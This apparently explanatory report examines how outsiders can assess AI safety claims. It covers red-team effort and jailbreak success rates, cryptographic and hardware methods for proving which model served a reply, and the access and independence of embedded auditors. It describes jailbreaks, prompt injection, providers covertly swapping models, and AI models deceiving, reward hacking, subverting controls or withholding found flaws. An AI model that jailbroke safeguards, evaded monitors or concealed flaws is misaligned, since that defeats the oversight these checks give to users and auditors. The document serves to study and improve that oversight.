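It may also be unclear whether two prompts exploit the same weakness or different ones, and with so few findings the answer can change the estimate considerably. If a reviewer matched 8 pairs instead of 10, the estimated total would rise from 30 to about 38, and with 12 pairs it would fall to 25. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and one of the five undiscovered weaknesses could be worse than all 25 known ones.

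Despite these problems, a developer that already employs several teams could make the estimate with little extra work. The Future of Life Institute lists FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and Gray Swan among the outside testers of GPT-5, and both looked for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. OpenAI could compare the weaknesses such teams found, provided the teams had worked separately. A large estimate of unfound weaknesses would be more informative than a small one, because easy weaknesses tend to make the estimate too low.

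### How results change with attacker effort

The clearest evidence that attackers' effort affects red-team results comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used far more computing power, and checked the successes by hand. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences, the success rate was as low as 1 percent with a fixed set of attacks and above 95 percent with an adaptive one.

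The study included a competition with more than 500 people, who broke every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks broke none. It doesn't show how expensive such attacks would be for a criminal, because it was designed around an attacker with ample resources. It also tested each defence separately, whereas commercial products often combine several.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how much effort it takes to jailbreak AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a range of malicious requests) in every system it tested. For biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. A report that said only whether the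 testers succeeded would have made the two systems look equally weak.

Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biological misuse. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier figure of seven hours was for a different subject, so the two figures do not show whether safeguards had improved.

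Testers can also measure effort in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared what it would cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. Readers can compare that cost with what a likely attacker could afford. FAR.AI's attacks did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show that other attacks would fail.

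### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. They disclose different things about their attack tests:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyberattack tasks, with safeguards on | Jailbreaks for biology, violence and cyberattack, with production safeguards off; prompt injection, with safeguards on |
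| Budget | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests for one outside team; over 6,700 prompts for another; 400 calls per run for an automated attacker | Results by number of attempts, up to 15 per scenario in the Gray Swan test |
| Findings | 11 possible breaks reported by one team, with Anthropic's reasons for discounting them | Success rates compared with earlier models |
| Open or withheld findings | No evidence of a critical jailbreak; no count of less serious ones still open | Public summary of a fuller internal report on safeguards |

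Anthropic's figures for hours and requests let readers judge how hard the testers tried. By Kaur's rule, however, the 6,500 requests count as far fewer than 6,500 trials. Trajectory Labs, which sent them, found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one of the 11 sessions involved only permitted work. Of the other ten, six produced no working attack, and four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model.

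Anthropic discounts those four cases because it expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little extra help. But running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would have tested that expectation. A stricter grader might have counted all four as successes, and readers can dispute Anthropic's count of zero only because it published the cases.

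OpenAI gives more information about repeated attempts. In one jailbreak test, automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed at a given number of attempts only if it resisted all of them. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so the result is better evidence of how the model handles new attacks. But OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect the product, so the results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

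OpenAI says its internal report contains details that could help attackers. A company in that position could still publish the number of unfixed weaknesses at each severity level, which would give an attacker little help.

### Whether red teaming is for show

Critics say some red teaming exists mainly to reassure the public. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws on work by Feffer and colleagues to argue that red teaming can become "security theater", because a company can choose which threats to test and then cite the exercise whenever people raise concerns. Reports are not always public and have no standard format. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the field has not agreed on scope, structure or assessment criteria. Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

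Defenders of red-teaming can point to faults that red teams found and developers then fixed. The UK AI Security Institute says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes. OpenAI describes its part of this work as ongoing and not tied to a particular launch, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity for a new product.

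OpenAI also says it improved GPT-5.6's protection against universal jailbreaks found through automated red teaming. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tests and attributes the gain to new training techniques, so the increase does not measure what red teaming contributed. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is stronger evidence of progress because an outside team measured it. The institute attributes the rise to extra layers of safeguards and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks, though it compared only two systems.

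The charge is therefore wrong about red teaming in general, but it may be true of a particular report. A company that announces "extensive red teaming" without giving the scope, the effort or any findings gives readers no way to tell whether the exercise was serious. The best sign that it was is a finding that readers can follow from discovery to fix to retest, preferably with the retest done by the people who found the problem. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends telling the red team what happens to its findings, which would also let the testers notice if a company had left a serious weakness unfixed.

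## Proving that the tested model is the one being served

Testers often examine a model before its release, and sometimes without the filters that customers get, as in GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests. A customer who sends a prompt gets back only text, which doesn't show which system produced it. The company, or a reseller that runs the model on its own machines, may have changed the system since the test.

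| Change after the test | Why the result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New weights | Further training can alter any behaviour, as it did when GPT-4o became more sycophantic. |
| Compression | Storing each weight with fewer digits saves money but changes some answers, possibly including refusals. |
| System prompt | These standing instructions can make the model more permissive or give it a role that the testers never tried. |
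| Filters | If the testers had the filters on and the company later loosens them, harmful answers that the filters stopped can reach users. |
| Routing | Some requests go to a cheaper model that the testers never saw. |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists further ways a provider can save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, cutting its reasoning short, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. Customers can't detect these practices from the text alone if the provider uses them on only a small share of requests.

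Compressing a model can change individual answers while barely changing its benchmark score. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two standard 8-bit versions of it. Both scored within 0.2 percentage points of the original's 83.2 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But on Wikipedia text, their top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the original's at 4.5 and 6.1 percent of positions. Solberg did not measure refusals, so the effect on safety is unknown.

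Routing some requests to a second model can be worse because that model may be much less safe. Suppose the tested model gives harmful help in 0.5 percent of cases and a cheaper one does so in 5 percent. If the provider sends a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 percent, almost three times the published figure.

Requesting a fixed version prevents accidental drift, but the customer still has to trust that the version's name leads to the same weights.

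### Comparing the answers

The easiest check needs no help from the provider. A tester sends the same prompts many times, with the same settings, to the model in the report and to the live service, then calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. Some difference will arise by chance, because models' answers are usually partly random. To allow for this, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets a thousand times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tested model and the live service are probably not the same.

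*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, applied a test of this type to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. Such a result doesn't show whether the cause was compression, further training or something else, or whether the change made the model less safe.

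The test is much less effective if the provider substitutes another model only occasionally. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 30 percent of the time, and a cheaper one does so 50 percent of the time. The table shows how many answers a tester would need from each service for an 80 percent chance of noticing the switch, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | "Yes" answers from the service | Answers needed from each service |
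|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | about 90 |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | about 8,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 30.2% | about 825,000 |

The tester also has to trust the reference that the service is compared with. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the original. For a closed model, an outside evaluator could save answers from the official test and compare the service's later answers with them. But a provider that recognised the evaluator's prompts could send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. An honest provider can also fail this comparison, since the same weights may give slightly different results on different chips.

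A cooperating provider can supply more than the model's text output. *TOPLOC* describes an add-on that records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it writes. Others can check these fingerprints with a fraction of the original computation and detect a change of model or prompt. Song objects that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Buenos Aires warn that statistical fingerprinting can be fooled. They propose that providers of open-weight models commit cryptographically to their calculations and let auditors check them afterwards.

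### Signed records from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose encrypted memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip measures the program and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this feature to tie a test result to the model that later serves customers:

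1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. An enclave starts from a published program, and both the auditor and the developer check the chip's signature to confirm which program is running.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single score. It signs the score together with fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and the signed record goes into a public log.
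5. When a customer sends a prompt, another enclave loads the weights and compares their fingerprint with the log. It stops if they differ. Otherwise the customer gets the answer with a signed record linking it to the tested model and its score.

This procedure also keeps a held-out test secret, because the developer never sees the questions. The auditor never sees the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for such models. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor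 with no enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and the researchers expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

The prototype could not hold the full model, so the design allows an enclave to compress the weights and sign a record that the compressed version came from the full model. A developer could then have the compressed version audited and serve the full model. The signature would prove that the two are related, but someone would still have to show that they behave alike on the questions that matter.

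Everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves by observing side effects such as timing and by interfering with memory. Running the audit on several manufacturers' chips would let each reader choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's chips could leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

A valid signature also helps only if somebody has checked the program it covers. In Anthropic's design for running models in secure hardware, a keyserver determines which environments are trusted. The company is exploring having outside parties check the code and run independent keyservers. Anything outside the enclave remains unproven, so a router could still send some customers to a different service. Customers who checked for a signed record would notice it was missing.

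### Cryptographic proof and FlashProve

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. It then sends an answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. The proofs discussed here are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing else about the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used this method to show that a model with private weights had achieved a stated test score.

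Checking such a proof takes far less work than running the model, because the prover turns the calculation into equations between polynomials. If the prover falsifies a step, the two sides of some equation become different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. With about 2⁶⁴ possible points and a degree of one million, a check at one random point would miss the difference less than once in 10 trillion tries. The prover can't choose which points are checked, because a cryptographic hash of its earlier messages determines them.

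These proofs used to be too slow for large models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a free prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The main measurements, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, were:

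| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request of 1,024 tokens | 58 seconds |
| Proving a batch of 24 such requests | 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.8 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model | about 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load tested |

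The speed of 110 tokens a second includes every token the model reads. By default, each proof checks only the one token after the 1,024-token window, so a batch of 24 proofs checks a token about every nine seconds. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, Anthropic also tried checking every token of the replies, which took no measurable extra time and checked about 39 tokens a second.

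### The baseline for the overhead

Press reports usually round the overhead of a proof to 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. But 孙 explains that the comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input all at once. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token because the model produces one token after another. For a chatbot that writes long replies, a proof would therefore take a smaller multiple of the total GPU time. The two systems compared also used different versions of the model. FlashProve used 4-bit weights converted to whole numbers, while vLLM ran an 8-bit version on eight GPUs.

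The slowdown measured for Sable, Solberg's rival system, depends on the software it is compared with. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own software. For a 4,096-token request, it takes about 90 times as long as running the model on a faster, widely used serving program.

FlashProve is clearly much faster than the earlier system, VerInf, but this comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its method. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that VerInf's proof, the only previous one for Llama 4 Maverick, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine far less powerful than an H100, and proved a somewhat different task.

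An auditor could choose past replies at random for the provider to prove, rather than requiring proof of every reply, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply has gone out. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen replies would give a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheated on 1 percent of requests. In Anthropic's comparison, proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 9 percent to the GPU time. The provider would have to keep full records until the auditor chose, which conflicts with any promise to delete customers' prompts immediately. The auditor would also have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

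### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

FlashProve can't yet cover most commercial use. Its limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. It also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token it scores highest, but commercial chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. Solberg adds that a provider could cut a reply short and FlashProve would accept the shortened reply as complete.

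Converting the model to whole numbers can also change its output. Anthropic found that the converted model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, the two models would agree on all 100 tokens of a passage less than once in a thousand times. A provider that serves the ordinary model may therefore be unable to prove an answer it produced honestly. It could serve the converted model instead, but then the safety tests would have to cover that version. FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply is more lenient than greedy decoding, so passing it is weaker evidence.

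The customer needs the complete input to check a proof, so a provider would have to reveal any confidential system prompt. The proof also covers only one model, so it does not show whether a separate filter examined the answer. Because the proof arrives after the answer, a customer may already have acted on a reply that an attacker had altered.

Trusting FlashProve requires trusting its cryptographic assumptions and its software. Its designers proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean to test the fast one. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally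 verified. An error there shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights.

Other designs avoid some of these limits but have their own. Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to check the ordinary model without converting it, and to cover hidden system prompts without revealing them. It checks random samples of the calculation, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Song's main full test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Maverick.

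Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", as Constantin reports. Its most promising use is linking a test to a product. If an evaluator and a customer both received proofs that matched the same commitment, they would know that the same weights had produced their answers, even if neither trusted the developer. Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use proofs to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. 孙 points out that such proofs would show that the chips had served those models but could not rule out that the company was also training other models.

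### Identity is not safety

If a test is flawed, proving that the tested model is the one being served does not fix the flaw. If an auditor loads 300 easy questions into an enclave, the chip will sign a perfect score. Statistical comparison has the same limit, because two copies of a dangerous model will give matching answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) similarly points out that an individual reply may be false even if the right model wrote it.

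One use Anthropic proposes is for a developer to prove, before releasing a software patch, that a named model spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and reported none. Outsiders could then be sure that the search took place, but they would still need other evidence that the model was good at finding such flaws and had received sensible instructions. The proof would be equally valid if the model had noticed a flaw and deliberately not reported it.

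## What an outside assessor needs: access, independence and freedom to publish

Judging whether a company's tests are good enough takes expertise, and readers have reason to prefer an expert who doesn't work for the company. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessors can confirm a company's claims, test them with independent methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks.

Outsiders still run a minority of the evaluations that companies report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

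Outside assessment depends on access, independence and freedom to publish, and a failure in any of them can make the report misleading. Suppose a company says it tested every model before release, but one test finished after the release. An assessor who can't see the release records can only repeat the company's claim. One who sees them but hopes for another contract may call the late test a minor exception. Even an independent assessor may be unable to disclose the late test if publication requires the company's permission.

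### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The similarly named levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what an assessor is allowed to see.

| Level | Access and time | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period, relying heavily on information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
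| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Conclusions that hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

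The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept a company's list of its models and test one of them thoroughly. If the company had left a model off the list, the auditor would miss it. An AAL-4 auditor would need to rule out any omission large enough to matter.

A longer audit doesn't necessarily provide a higher level of assurance, because an auditor could spend a year testing one chatbot without learning how the company decides what to release. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

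### How much access is enough

Assessors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model's inner workings a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

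| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect that a developer has substituted the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer the auditor gained access to; more queries and computing power helped modestly |

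With enough applications, an auditor can measure a fairness gap well without seeing inside the model. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent from another, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will estimate this gap with a standard error of about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

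Extra queries help less against a developer that swaps answers, because each reply may look normal by itself. The model's early layers probably help because they retain more detail about the input, which makes a mismatch with the auditor's query easier to spot.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, access to more layers sometimes failed to improve the results, while more computing power still helped. This matters because an auditor may not have examples of the kind of deception a new model uses.

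A company that won't share a model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but for an auditor looking for manipulation, extra queries would be a poor substitute. The number of queries needed to make up for missing internal access may be different for commercial systems. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and better-designed probes might do more with the same resources. The experiments also didn't measure the value of documents or conversations with staff.

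### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements with outside assessors, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited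 rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

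Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They want to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

The terms compare as follows:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
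|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months (Apollo); an on-site team for six weeks (Transluce) |
| Payment | METR accepts none, but uses free tokens | METR accepts none; Apollo favours fair pay for evaluators |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
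| Veto or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | The protocols provide for discussions with employees |
| Ending the arrangement | Access depends on Anthropic's continued consent | The Apollo and Transluce pilots end after a fixed period unless the parties extend them |

An assessor's conversations with staff are most useful if managers are absent and can't find out who said what. An engineer who knows that a test finished late might not say so in front of the person who approved the release. Working in the company's office makes it easier for an assessor to talk to staff informally, but an employee who fears retaliation would also want a written guarantee of confidentiality.

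OpenAI's pilots are much larger than the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Apollo's six staff will put in about 500 working days if they work full time for four months, compared with 18 for that investigation. But a large team can still lack the access it needs. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

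NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible assessors and let them in voluntarily. He also thinks OpenAI may be right that the programme meets the company's commitments under the White House accord, a weaker voluntary agreement signed in late September.

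Altman's pledge didn't specify what access would be given, when it would start or the minimum time it would last, so outsiders can't check whether the November agreements fulfilled it. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. If its final report reaches no conclusion, Apollo can tell readers whether missing access was the reason.

### Vetoes and redactions

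A company that can veto an assessor's reports can give the public a false impression even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an assessor completes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers see seven reviews, only one of them critical.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report. They found it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had a veto over the review but did not use it or redact anything. The reviewers made small changes after comments from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic's restraint is reassuring about this review, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would have treated a more damaging one.

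Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to require redactions, including of customers' data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR, which has read the redacted passages, may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they hide.

METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It applied the statement's transparency rules in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

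That assessment also shows how much a company can remove even when it has no veto. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible because the assessment concerned how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, and a competitor would like to know what worked.

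According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. An assessor's report should therefore include the terms that applied to that assessment, since a general announcement may not describe them.

Readers of a heavily redacted assessment have to trust the assessor's judgement. Cotra thinks they should only have to trust that the assessor isn't lying, and should be able to decide for themselves what the evidence means. METR came closer to this in its report on the Hugging Face breach, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code the investigators used. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible, partly because assessors have limited time to prepare material for publication.

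### Social ties, money and authority

Responding to the announcement of Anthropic's plan, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that under the stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw if it applied the same standard.

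METR's finances are less open to this criticism. It depends mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, accepts no payment for its risk assessments and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. But it uses a significant number of free tokens from developers, for engineering and research as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR's work would become more expensive, though probably not impossible.

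Gyges is right that METR is small. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six outsiders can't follow everything that Anthropic's much larger safety and security staff do, so they have to choose what to examine. Six people may be enough for a careful study of one question, but not for continuous supervision of the company.

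The strongest point is about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings, and a regulator can order it to change its behaviour. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the company has since given up its veto. METR still needs Anthropic's consent to be there, and can only publish or advise.

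Anthropic wants outsiders to examine safety information that it considers too sensitive to publish, and to publish reasoned conclusions about it. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is a good argument for giving METR access. Gyges's objections don't refute it, but they do count against calling METR a supervisor. A reader can reasonably treat METR as a well-informed source whose access depends on the company.

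*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. These critics fear that an assessor will exaggerate the danger, whereas Gyges fears that METR will be too lenient. The funding study gives both some reason for concern, since it found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the outside evaluations.

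Charging AI companies for assessments would make assessors less dependent on donors and let more organisations do the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. But an auditor who needs repeat business has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

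Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, and it would meet the same commitment as a developer that commissioned a much tougher assessment. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if governments required accreditation. That is a reason for caution about her remedy, but anyone can check her criticism against the wording of the accord.

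### Evidence that independence changes findings

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required some industrial plants to submit regular environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

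The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made the following changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a good result.
- Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
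- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

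Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Even a firm with an excellent reputation may therefore write a lenient report if the company being audited chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it.

The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell precisely how much each contributed. In principle, rechecks are a powerful deterrent. If inspectors recheck one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance that at least one will be rechecked. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on AI auditors, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation, modeled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

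Gujarat's solution would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and expect a similar figure, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model's behaviour indicates a dangerous tendency. There are also too few qualified assessors to assign them at random. METR refuses payment, which removes the conflict of interest most directly studied in the experiment, but it still needs the company's goodwill to keep its access. Random rechecks would be easier to adopt. For example, a second assessor could recheck a random sample of the transcripts that the first judged harmless.

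### What companies do with the findings

Pollution fell in Gujarat because a regulator could penalise the plants, but AI companies can often ignore an outside assessor's findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence on whether they do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

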